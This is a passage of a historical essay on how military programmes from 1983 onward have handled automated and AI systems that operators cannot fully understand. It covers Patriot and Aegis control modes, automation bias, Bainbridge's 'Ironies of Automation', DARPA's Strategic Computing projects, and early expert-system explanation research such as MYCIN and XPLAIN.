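# How military AI programmes have handled systems that operators cannot fully understand, 1983 to 2026

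## What does it mean for a system to exceed its operators' comprehension?

Since the early 1980s, armed forces have used computer systems that their operators could not fully understand. Operators are the people who use or supervise a system in the field, such as a missile crew, a pilot or an analyst at a screen. They usually have less time to learn how it works than the engineers who built it or the commanders who ordered its use. The early systems were air defence computers, which sort radar contacts into friends and enemies, and expert systems, which reason with rules written down from human specialists. Many of the newer ones contain learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote.

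Defence research bodies have tried to close the gap between what systems do and what their operators understand by funding software that explains its own output, redesigning displays, changing training, limiting what a machine may do alone, running tests and writing policy. Whether any of this worked depends on what an operator needs to understand, and "understand" covers more than one ability.

### Three tests

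An operator comprehends a system when they can predict what it will do, explain why it did it, and tell when it is likely to be wrong. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out similar aims for its programme on learned models in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. It wanted machines that could explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, requires that a system do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand.

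Knowing when a system is wrong is a separate part of comprehension, because a crew can predict and explain the system's actions without it. Suppose a missile crew knows that its computer will fire at anything it classes as a ballistic missile, and that it classes contacts by their speed, position and radio emissions. The crew can then predict the shot and afterwards give the reason for it, but they cannot tell from this knowledge alone that the contact now on the screen is a friendly jet the computer has misclassified.

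John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who spent more than 35 years around the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, doubts that weapons crews can get by with as little knowledge of their systems as drivers have of their brakes. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that operators often need deep knowledge of a complex system, including how its control algorithms produce its actions, to step in at the right moment. He adds that automation tends to increase the training required, although buyers expect the opposite.

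### Three ways to fail them

Some systems work too fast, or handle too much data, for their operators to follow. When Patriot engages a ballistic missile, there are too many steps in too few seconds for a person to take part in each one. An engineer could retrace the logic from the log afterwards, but the crew has no time to do so before the missile arrives. Any remedy therefore has to come from limits that people set on the machine before the engagement.

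In other cases the engineers know something that the crew does not. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it), reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's software misclassifying radar contacts, but that this information never reached operator training or procedures. Crews could be taught this kind of information, but a lack of money or training time, secrecy, or a reluctance to tell soldiers that their weapon makes mistakes prevents it.

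Learned models pose a harder problem because there may be nobody who understands their logic. An engineer can print every number inside such a model and still be unable to explain why it turned left. According to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, software agents from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory flew a modified fighter, the X-62A, through combat manoeuvres on 12 test flights in December 2022. Edwards AFB explained that high risk and the lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of such flying, so the X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI. They never had to do so in the dogfights. This is a good record, but it does little to explain why the agents flew as they did.

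William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether acceptable test results can justify using a system whose method remains unknown. He warns that the system may be reaching right answers for the wrong reasons, and that the same method may later produce disastrous results. He concedes that people make mistakes too, but argues that others can usually work out what went wrong and learn from it, which may be impossible with an opaque model. He also raises the case of several linked AI systems, where an engineer might be able to explain each part but nobody could explain the output of the whole.

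These failures can occur together. A learned model in a dogfight, for example, is both fast and opaque. It still matters which failure is at work, because each needs a different remedy. Better courses and manuals help when engineers have withheld information from a crew, but not when nobody understands the system. Slowing the machine down gives people time to trace a system's written rules, but it doesn't help them understand a model without written rules.

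### Who has to act

How much an operator must understand depends partly on what the system is allowed to do without permission. Hawley describes a continuum from manual control to full autonomy. Under manual control, people do most or all of the work. Under in-the-loop control, the system acts only after a human authorises the action. Under on-the-loop control, which engineers also call supervisory control, the system acts by itself while a human monitors it and can step in. Under full autonomy, the human has no chance to intervene.

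Patriot, which the Army first fielded in January 1984, has both of the middle arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threatening targets, but the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) found close equivalents to Patriot's modes in Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system.

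| Control | If the crew does nothing | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No shot | Crew assigns each radar contact an identity | Same |
| In the loop | No shot | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" doctrine |
| On the loop | The system fires | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |

The second column matters most. Under authorisation, a crew that is confused, distracted or undecided produces no launch. Under a veto the same crew produces one. On-the-loop control therefore asks much more of the third test, since the operator has to notice that something is wrong, be sure enough to act on it, and do so before the missile goes. (Patriot crews can also abort a missile in flight, which buys a little more time.)

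However, in-the-loop control is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because both Patriot and Aegis can also identify contacts automatically. An operator may therefore be authorising a shot at a target that the computer has already labelled hostile, and if he has no independent way to check the label, his approval adds little. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

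The engineering also doesn't settle which form of control is in use. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, according to which the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The Pentagon's categories of "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons roughly match in the loop and on the loop, respectively. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both, but has not formally defined that phrase.

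### Brittleness, trust and automation bias

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the firm had adapted the engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works much lower, among airliners, allied jets and radar clutter. Hawley's early studies supported the view that its algorithms were too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that they worked well in routine situations but failed in unusual or ambiguous ones. The Army initially told crews to leave the automatic mode off. Over the following two decades, as the Army added automation to cope with new threats, crews gradually went from controlling the system to supervising it.

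It is hard to know how far to rely on a brittle system. Researchers want operators to have calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. The situation matters because a system's average record can be much better than its record in rare cases. Suppose a system labels 999 of every 1,000 ordinary contacts correctly but gets half of the ambiguous ones wrong, and one contact in a thousand is ambiguous. Overall, it would be right about 99.85 per cent of the time. A crew could watch it for months, judge its average performance accurately, and then trust it just as much on the one ambiguous contact, where its label is as likely to be wrong as right. Hawley therefore argues that crews have to build trust gradually, from experience that includes hard cases, and that this trust will always be specific to the situation.

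The most common way for trust to go wrong is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues separate errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. They attribute both to the user's experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and habits. The organisational causes get less attention than they should. After Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Science Board (2005), an independent advisory committee to the US defence secretary, reported that the operating protocol had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

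Too little trust can also kill people. In a saturation attack, many ballistic missiles arrive together, and operators who check every engagement may fall behind and let some through. Hawley accepts that defending against such an attack requires a lot of automation.

### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the trouble with supervising machines had been described before Patriot reached its first unit. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These usually consist of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

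Taking over from an automated system is hard because automation has removed the operator's practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills and knowledge of the process both fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. The job also needs more skill than usual at that point, because something has already gone wrong.

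Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. She also argues that when a computer is installed because it weighs more factors and makes decisions faster and better than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear on what basis they can do so if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place. She concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

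In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even when this is technically inferior. She also argued that if a failure unfolds in seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

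*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from other people's studies, some of which count against its argument. In one, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. Applying the paper's argument about factories to weapons also needs care. Operators can make many plants safe by shutting them down, whereas a missile battery that stops during an attack leaves whatever it was defending exposed. Plant operators probably also get better practice, because they see the real process every day, while a missile crew may have to fight without ever having seen a real engagement.

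### The institutions and their records

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays universities and companies to do research that the armed services would not start themselves. The Army, Navy and Air Force also run their own laboratories, which work more closely with the equipment and crews. The Army's laboratories produced Hawley's work on Patriot. The Defense Science Board reviewed programmes and accidents from outside the chain of command. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary since 2025), approved merging the Defense Science Board with another advisory board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (War Department, 2026). In Britain the corresponding bodies are the Ministry of Defence and its research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

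Bainbridge's paper appeared in 1983, the year DARPA opened Strategic Computing, a large programme to build AI for military use. Patriot entered service the following January. Automated control is older, as Safeguard shows, but the early 1980s added a general argument about the operator's position and machines in the field on which it could be tested for decades.

Most of the evidence comes from accident reviews, laboratory reports, programme evaluations and policy directives published by the United States. There is less British, NATO, Israeli and Chinese material. The evidence therefore overrepresents American practices, such as the Army's short training courses and quick rotation of crews, which other forces may not share. The American record also has large gaps. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot remains classified, and the public summary covers its findings and recommendations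 in three pages.

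## What did the first military AI programmes expect of their users?

Strategic Computing, which DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993, had three showpieces: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and planning tools for the Navy. DARPA hoped the machines would take orders in ordinary English, work out what people wanted and explain their own advice, and it did not expect users to learn how the machines reasoned. The programme produced useful tools for Navy planners, who had hours to look over the results, but not for fighter pilots, who would have had seconds.

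Most of this account comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records, and relied heavily on interviews and papers from former staff. In its plan of 28 October 1983, DARPA proposed spending about $600 million in a first phase, starting with $50 million in the first year and levelling off at $150 million a year. President Reagan signed the first appropriation that December. The money came more slowly than planned. DARPA spent $68.2 million in 1985 instead of $95 million, and the yearly allocation never rose above $132 million. The programme cost almost exactly $1 billion in total.

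The three applications were meant partly to win funding from Congress. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, parallel computers and AI software and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would not fund anything so abstract, and insisted on a product for each armed service. Roland and Shiman conclude that neither man listened very carefully to what the services wanted. Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, but the Navy was already doing secret research on underwater navigation, so the Army got a land vehicle it had not asked for.

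All three applications depended on expert systems, and the plan assumed much better ones than existed. Expert systems in 1983 held about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 a second. The land vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, and the naval system about 20,000 rules. The technology was also young. Martin (1986) counted 179 expert systems in a 1985 catalogue for *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, a review for an Air Force laboratory. More than half were research prototypes, and only nine were on sale.

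### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA asked the least of the Autonomous Land Vehicle's intended users. Soldiers would give it a reconnaissance mission, and it would plan a route, drive up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, look over the target and report back. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract in August 1984, worth $10.6 million over 42 months.

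In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a paved road near Denver for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. Software looked for the edges of the road in camera images and calculated a path between them. When this failed, the vehicle used stored data instead, which it did 18 times. By November 1987 it was averaging 14 kilometres an hour and steering around plastic rubbish bins.

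The engineers had written every line of this software, but they could not predict from one day to the next whether it would find the road. Low autumn sun reflecting off polished pebbles in the tarmac disrupted it, as did tree shadows, repair patches and dirt tracked onto the surface by heavy vehicles. The University of Maryland, which supplied the road-following software, wrote four successive versions. One worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but not bends, and a version that handled both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. On the three tests of comprehension, the engineers could often explain a failure afterwards but could not predict it. Training probably could not have prepared soldiers to do better.

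Soldiers never had to work with the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot vehicle that Martin Marietta built for DARPA. Pressure to stage successful demonstrations led the company to favour software that would work on the test road, and university researchers complained that they could not get their own methods onto the vehicle. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer objected that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

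### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate had a much clearer purpose, which was to help pilots cope with information overload. According to Martin, this had become a serious problem as the pilot's job shifted from controlling an airframe to managing complex systems with many displays and controls. DARPA wanted a kind of electronic crew member, which its staff compared to R2-D2, the robot that rides behind the pilot in *Star Wars*. From 1986, two teams competed to build it under Air Force supervision. Lockheed received $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million. Each company also paid half the cost of its work, hoping for an advantage in the contest to build the next fighter.

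Five expert systems would share the job. One would monitor the aircraft's condition, such as its fuel, power and hydraulics, and another would assess outside threats. A third would prepare and revise the mission plan, a fourth would recommend tactics, and the fifth would handle communication with the pilot. The pilot would not have to follow the reasoning of any of the five. He would read the displays and speak to the system, using a vocabulary of perhaps 50 commands that a computer could recognise over cockpit noise.

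This arrangement had a hidden problem, according to an account of the programme by Good Science Project, an American group that studies how governments fund research. Each expert system was built for its own objective, and when Lockheed's team combined them, they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. For example, the tactics system might recommend a hard turn while the mission planner recommended holding course to save fuel. To choose sensibly between them, the pilot had to know what each system was meant to achieve, which was work the machine was supposed to spare him.

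Lockheed's solution was to have the system work out what the pilot was trying to do and fit its advice to that. The system used what Lockheed called a plan and goal graph, which links each goal, such as surviving a missile attack, to the plans that could achieve it, and each plan to the actions that make it up. The software tracks the pilot's actions and follows the links upwards. If he turns sharply and loses height, it searches for a plan that contains both actions and a goal that the plan would serve. It can then leave out the advice about fuel, because that belongs to a goal he has set aside for the moment.

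The weakness is that one action can belong to several plans. A pilot who turns away may be evading a missile, setting up an attack or going home. If the software infers the wrong plan, its advice will be consistent but irrelevant. The pilot also has something new to understand, because what the machine shows him now depends on its inferences about him, which he cannot easily see. Martin's review had a section on the need for the system and its users to have models of each other. The plan and goal graph supplied only the machine's model of the pilot.

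How much the machine could do without the pilot's approval varied from task to task. In March 1988 Lockheed ran its system in a simulated cockpit, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. Good Science Project's wording suggests that the machine released the flares itself but only advised on the manoeuvre. That division would make sense, because wasting a flare does little harm, while an unexpected manoeuvre could be fatal. Roland and Shiman picture the pilot launching a weapon by saying "Fire!".

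The demonstration impressed the Air Force, but the system took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. Nobody considered this a failure in 1988, because much of the software was not running on the fastest machines available and everyone expected computers to improve. A second demonstration, in November 1989, showed that the system could reason from less perfect sensor data. McDonnell's entry had done poorly in the first round.

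The team then stopped experimenting and turned to conservative technology that could run in real time, but accounts differ on why. According to Good Science Project, the Air Force was so pleased that it chose to push for a system it could put into aircraft within three years. Roland and Shiman say that DARPA ordered the change, to the shock of people on the programme. A presidential commission had recommended in 1986 that DARPA build prototypes for use in the field, and Congress was asking what Strategic Computing had produced. Their account seems more reliable because it draws on the recollections of Carl Lizza, the Air Force officer who managed the work.

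The final version flew its simulated missions in June 1992. The official verdict was an "unqualified success", but Lizza called the behaviour of the cockpit displays "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No pilot's associate had entered service by the end of the decade.

The hurry was only one cause. Good Science Project reports that the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the positions that would result from them, which a tactical adviser needs to do. In a 1991 paper, Lizza and Sheila Banks, the project's chief engineer, listed what the underlying research had not supplied, including methods for reasoning under uncertainty, for modelling pilots, and for verifying and validating such systems. Without a way to validate the software's advice, the Air Force had no firm basis for telling pilots when to rely on it.

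### Planning tools for the Pacific Fleet

The Navy's programme went better, and its users had a larger part in it. DARPA and the Navy set up a test bed near the operations centre at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. It received the same data as the headquarters, but the engineers isolated it so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers and technicians tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. The Navy also set the requirements itself, whereas DARPA had guessed at them for other applications.

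The first of five planned expert systems, called FRESH, monitored the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped staff allocate them to tasks. The developers installed it in June 1986. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it was doing work in 90 minutes that usually took the staff 15 hours. Staff could type questions to it in naval English, through a language program with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words.

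Several things made FRESH easier to accept than a cockpit adviser. The staff had always done the job by hand, so they knew what a good answer looked like. The headquarters could keep using its old methods while the test bed worked on the same data, so officers could compare the two. They also had time to look up a ship's state if its allocation seemed odd, and they could correct a mistake they caught by revising the plan. Bainbridge asked how anyone can check a computer that decides better than they do. The staff could check FRESH because they already understood the task, which the machine did faster.

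That acceptance covered readiness and allocation. Work on the second system, which compared American and hostile forces, did not begin until August 1987, and the systems meant to simulate campaigns, write operational plans and propose strategy for the whole theatre came later. Officers would have found a proposed strategy much harder to check than a list of available ships. Roland and Shiman credit the effort with two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis for the Navy.

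A related system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. It assessed threats to the ships around the carrier and recommended responses. The Navy found it useful in exercises that May, and an improved version went on a six-month tour of the western Pacific, although it could not yet keep up with events in real time.

Secrecy can keep a crew from learning what engineers know about a system. On the *Carl Vinson*, it also kept many of the system's builders at Carnegie Mellon University from knowing what the crew's machine contained. They did not have security clearances, or did not want them, so they could not see the classified facts and rules that the Navy had put into the system. The team developed it with invented data, handed it over twice a year, and got it back with the real contents removed.

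### The human-electronic crew

The Pilot's Associate programme raised questions that its contracts did not settle. In April 1987 US Air Force researchers presented a paper in London and Swansea on sharing work between a pilot and an "electronic crewmember". Both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether such a pair was really a team, and why anyone would still need a pilot. In response, the Royal Air Force and the US Air Force held a series of joint workshops, the first two hosted by the German Air Force. The 1988 workshop covered whether humans and electronic crew could work together, the 1990 workshop whether the team was maturing, and the 1994 workshop, in Cambridge, whether anyone could trust it.

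According to *The Human-Electronic Crew* (edited by Taylor and Reising, 1995), the proceedings of the Cambridge meeting, aircrew had no objection to an electronic crew member, provided that it never surprised them and that they were always in command. They asked designers to involve them from the earliest stage. They also wanted decision aids to give them information relevant to their own decision criteria, so that they would not become button-pushers following the machine. However, the organisers noted that missions were becoming so complex, and crews so small, that pilots would probably need more automated help than aircrew had asked for.

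The demand for no surprises concerns predictability, the first of the three tests, and it comes before any wish for explanations. It is hard to reconcile with the Pilot's Associate, which changed its behaviour according to its estimate of the pilot's intentions. The more closely such a system adapts to the pilot, the harder it is for the pilot to predict what it will do.

Group Captain G. A. Miller, who sponsored human factors research at the British Ministry of Defence, opened the meeting by arguing that aircrew must stay in command. He said that there was no agreed model of human intelligence, so nobody could build an electronic equivalent, and that computers could not match human ingenuity in unexpected situations. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves people to handle the rare and difficult cases, and Bainbridge had shown eleven years earlier that monitoring prepares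 them badly for those. Miller also cited the RAF's Jaguar aircraft, whose original navigation and attack system fitted so poorly into the cockpit that people thought it had contributed to several fatal accidents. Almost ten years passed before the RAF had a satisfactory replacement.

Software designers at the meeting said that many parts of an electronic crew member existed but nobody had integrated them, and that it was unclear whether the whole could run in real time. Human factors specialists reported real progress on guidelines for building trust. These were the opinions of about 60 invited specialists, many of whom were building such systems. One team leader said there was no question of the electronic crew member's worth, although the American experience gave some reason to doubt it. By then the US Army had adopted some of the results for a helicopter version, and France, Britain and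 Germany were developing their own cockpit assistants.

### The critics

Opposition to Strategic Computing began before Congress had voted any money. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and became a formal organisation in March 1983. Its leading voices included Severo Ornstein, a computer scientist, and Terry Winograd, a pioneer of AI research. They argued that because military applications drove the programme, even people who worked only on chips or software would be contributing to autonomous weapons. They warned that a reconnaissance vehicle could easily become a robot tank, and asked who would write its rules of engagement and how it would recognise friendly soldiers, or women and children in its path.

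More generally, they objected that AI would be unreliable in the kinds of situations that combat produces. An expert system has rules only for situations that somebody foresaw, and an enemy has every reason to create others. Ornstein said that the field had been "full of false promises and hype". The group worried most about nuclear war, and suspected that Strategic Computing was a front for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence project, whose software became the subject of a separate dispute.

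Two members of a Defense Science Board panel had related doubts, though DARPA already had its funding by the time the panel reported in December 1984. Robert Everett, who had helped to develop the SAGE air defence system, wrote in the report that the military needed "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve" more than it needed computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software effort for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that the programme would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not yet ready to be solved.

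DARPA answered the argument about reliability mostly on technical grounds. Cooper told Congress that existing supercomputers only did arithmetic, and that the new machines would process symbols and so realise the potential of AI. The 1983 plan assumed that software could represent the confusion of battle. The naval system would make inferences that "explicitly include uncertainty", simulate the options and explain its conclusions. Cooper handled the question of authority less well. When two senators asked him whether a president would have time to decide whether to use missile defences in space, he dismissed the question as hypothetical and accused one of them, Joseph Biden, of turning the hearing into a carnival. Privately he doubted that missile defence would work, and he helped move it out of DARPA.

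The critics were right about reliability. The land vehicle lost its way in changing sunlight on a road its engineers knew well, and the Pilot's Associate could not recognise some manoeuvres. Neither faced an enemy trying to deceive it, so both would presumably have done worse in combat. Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, later conceded that the first generation had been narrow and brittle. Brachman, Gunning and Burke, who are DARPA insiders, write in *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) that the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed", and that narrow AI systems tend to fail catastrophically when they meet something they cannot handle.

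The critics were mostly wrong about what the programme would build. Roland and Shiman found no evidence that it was a front for missile defence, and it produced no autonomous weapon. But in 1986 DARPA added a project for an aircraft that would find and attack targets far behind enemy lines by itself, close to what the critics had predicted for the land vehicle.

DARPA was right that expert systems could help military staff, as long as the staff had the time and knowledge to check them. Besides FRESH, Strategic Computing paid for DART, a program that planned the movement of supplies and troops. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. They do not show the calculation, and the claim needs some caution, but nobody makes a similar claim for the cockpit or the vehicle.

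DARPA's hopes for self-driving vehicles were also more premature than mistaken. Brachman and colleagues include an account by Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won a DARPA race across more than 130 miles of desert trails in 2005. No vehicle had lasted 30 minutes in the previous year's race, but five finished in 2005, 18 years after the Autonomous Land Vehicle's last formal demonstration. The critics had asked a harder question, whether a machine could tell friendly soldiers and children from the enemy, and DARPA never tested its land vehicle on this.

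## Could expert systems explain themselves?

DARPA's 1983 plan for Strategic Computing included a naval system that would explain its own conclusions. This was a reasonable expectation, because an expert system's rules are close to plain English and the program can record which ones it uses. Stanford researchers had already done this in the 1970s with MYCIN, a medical program that began as Edward Shortliffe's doctoral project. According to Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, MYCIN used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections and was 69 per cent accurate on a set of test cases, on par with human experts.

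### Replaying the rules

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looks up the rules that could settle the goal and tries them in turn. Each rule has conditions, and a condition that the program cannot yet confirm becomes a new goal with rules of its own. If no rule can settle a goal, the program asks the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN records these steps in a tree. Each entry holds a goal, the question the program asked or the rules it tried, and why any rule failed.

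When MYCIN asks for a piece of information, the doctor can type WHY. The program then goes one step up its reasoning tree and prints the goal behind the question and the rule that connects the two. It lists the rule's conditions in two groups, those already established and those still to be checked. If the doctor types HOW, the program goes down the tree instead, to the rules that established a fact or to the doctor's own earlier answer. The English comes from templates. MYCIN's builders made every rule out of about 60 basic functions and wrote templates only for those functions, so a new rule needed no new text.

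An air defence program built in the same way might contain these three rules, invented here for illustration:

1. If an aircraft gives no friendly reply and is on an attack profile, it is hostile (0.8).
2. If an aircraft is faster than 400 knots and lower than 5,000 feet, it is on an attack profile (0.9).
3. If an aircraft's transponder does not answer a challenge, it gives no friendly reply (1.0).

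A transponder is a radio that answers a signal with the aircraft's identity. The numbers are certainty factors, a term from MYCIN, and measure how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion, with 1 meaning certain.

Suppose radar shows an unknown aircraft at 480 knots but cannot measure its height. To identify it, the program tries rule 1. It checks the first condition using rule 3, which applies because the aircraft has not answered a challenge. It checks the second condition using rule 2. The speed fits, but the height is missing, so the program asks the operator for it.

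If the operator types WHY, the program prints that the height helps determine whether the aircraft is on an attack profile, and that the speed already exceeds 400 knots, so a height below 5,000 feet would satisfy rule 2. If the operator types WHY again, the program cites rule 1, under which an attack profile and the missing reply together would make the aircraft hostile. The operator then enters a height of 3,000 feet from another radar. MYCIN's arithmetic multiplies a rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its weakest condition, so the attack profile scores 0.9 and the hostile label scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the operator now types HOW at each step, the program traces the label back through rules 1, 2 and 3 to the radar speed, the unanswered challenge and the operator's entry of 3,000 feet.

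This replay is accurate because it comes from the rules the program used. It would help the operator catch a mistyped height and predict that the program would not have applied rule 2 to an aircraft at 6,000 feet. But it would not help him judge whether rule 2 is a good guide in this case. The rule exists because attackers fly low to hide from radar. If the aircraft has just taken off from a friendly airfield nearby, it is low for a different reason, and an operator who knew the purpose of rule 2 could discount it. The program does not contain the reason for the rule, so typing WHY again would not reveal it.

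### What the rules left out

William Clancey, one of the Stanford researchers who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, found this gap when he built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) writes that he expected a routine engineering job and found it "completely surprising" how little the explanations could help a student.

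One of Clancey's examples is MYCIN's rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule, but it had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to break the rule when a child's life is at risk. Clancey points out that experts depart from rules in unusual cases because they can reason about what justifies them.

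Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were not medical evidence. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. Its author assumed that children are not alcoholics and included the age condition only to stop the program from asking about their drinking. A replay of the rule printed both conditions in the same way, so a student could easily mistake age for a risk factor. The order of the questions was also misleading, because the replay did not show whether an expert had arranged the conditions to follow a sensible diagnostic strategy or the program had simply tried its rules in numerical order.

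Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who led MYCIN's development, similarly wrote that a program with uniform rules cannot distinguish chance associations and statistical correlations from causes and definitions (quoted in Fikes and Garvey, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, 2020). The distinction helps in judging when a system is likely to be wrong, because a definition will still hold in the next war, but a rule based on how enemy pilots flew in the last one may not.

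Adding the missing reasons is hard. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often could not. Some explanations are also satisfying but false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited the explanation, although the sign itself was still useful. Clancey later concluded in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that such justifications help people see why somebody wrote a rule and improve it, but do not prove it correct.

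### Keeping the reasons

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to record the reasons behind an expert system's steps while the program was being written. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an expert system to a cook who bakes a good cake from a recipe but cannot justify the recipe, because the cook does not know what the baking powder is for.

His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses only slightly above the useful one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run it and ask questions aloud. They asked how the program calculated things, why its advice made sense, and what its terms meant. A replay could answer only the first kind. For example, if a doctor typed "why?" when the program asked for the patient's calcium level, it printed that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium,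 which was a step in checking sensitivities, which was a step in beginning therapy.

Swartout's replacement system, XPLAIN, had two stores of knowledge. One held facts about causes, such as the fact that high calcium and digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can be fatal. The other held general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug if the patient's condition adds to its dangerous effects. A program-writing program started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller and smaller steps, matching the principles against the facts and recording each match. It found that high calcium and low potassium were both reasons to reduce the dose. When a doctor typed "why?" at the calcium question, XPLAIN used the record to print the causal chain and pointed out the similarity to potassium, which it had already explained.

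Built this way, the air defence program would contain the fact that low flight hides an aircraft from radar and the principle that crews should suspect aircraft that seem to be hiding. An operator who typed WHY would see both and could notice that neither applies beside a runway.

XPLAIN produced the program and its justifications in one process, so they matched. Explanations that programmers write separately can fall out of date when the code changes. Experts still had to supply the facts and principles, and a justification built on incomplete facts could sound convincing but be wrong. XPLAIN also did not handle questions about what terms meant. Swartout's sample answers are clearly better than the old ones, but they do not show whether they helped doctors make better decisions.

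Military research bodies paid for much of this research, though not for XPLAIN, which Swartout built with support from the National Institutes of Health. Clancey's 1982 paper came out of a Stanford project on teaching, funded by a $396,325 Office of Naval Research contract under the Navy's personnel and training research programme. DARPA paid for XPLAIN's successor, the Explainable Expert Systems framework, as part of Strategic Computing. According to *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore, 1991), this framework also recorded general problem-solving strategies and definitions of the system's terms, which XPLAIN had lacked. Its main prototype advised programmers on improving code written in the programming language Lisp. Programmers, unlike pilots using a system such as the Pilot's Associate, can read a justification at leisure, so the prototype did little to show whether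 explanations would help in combat.

### Rules that a crew could change

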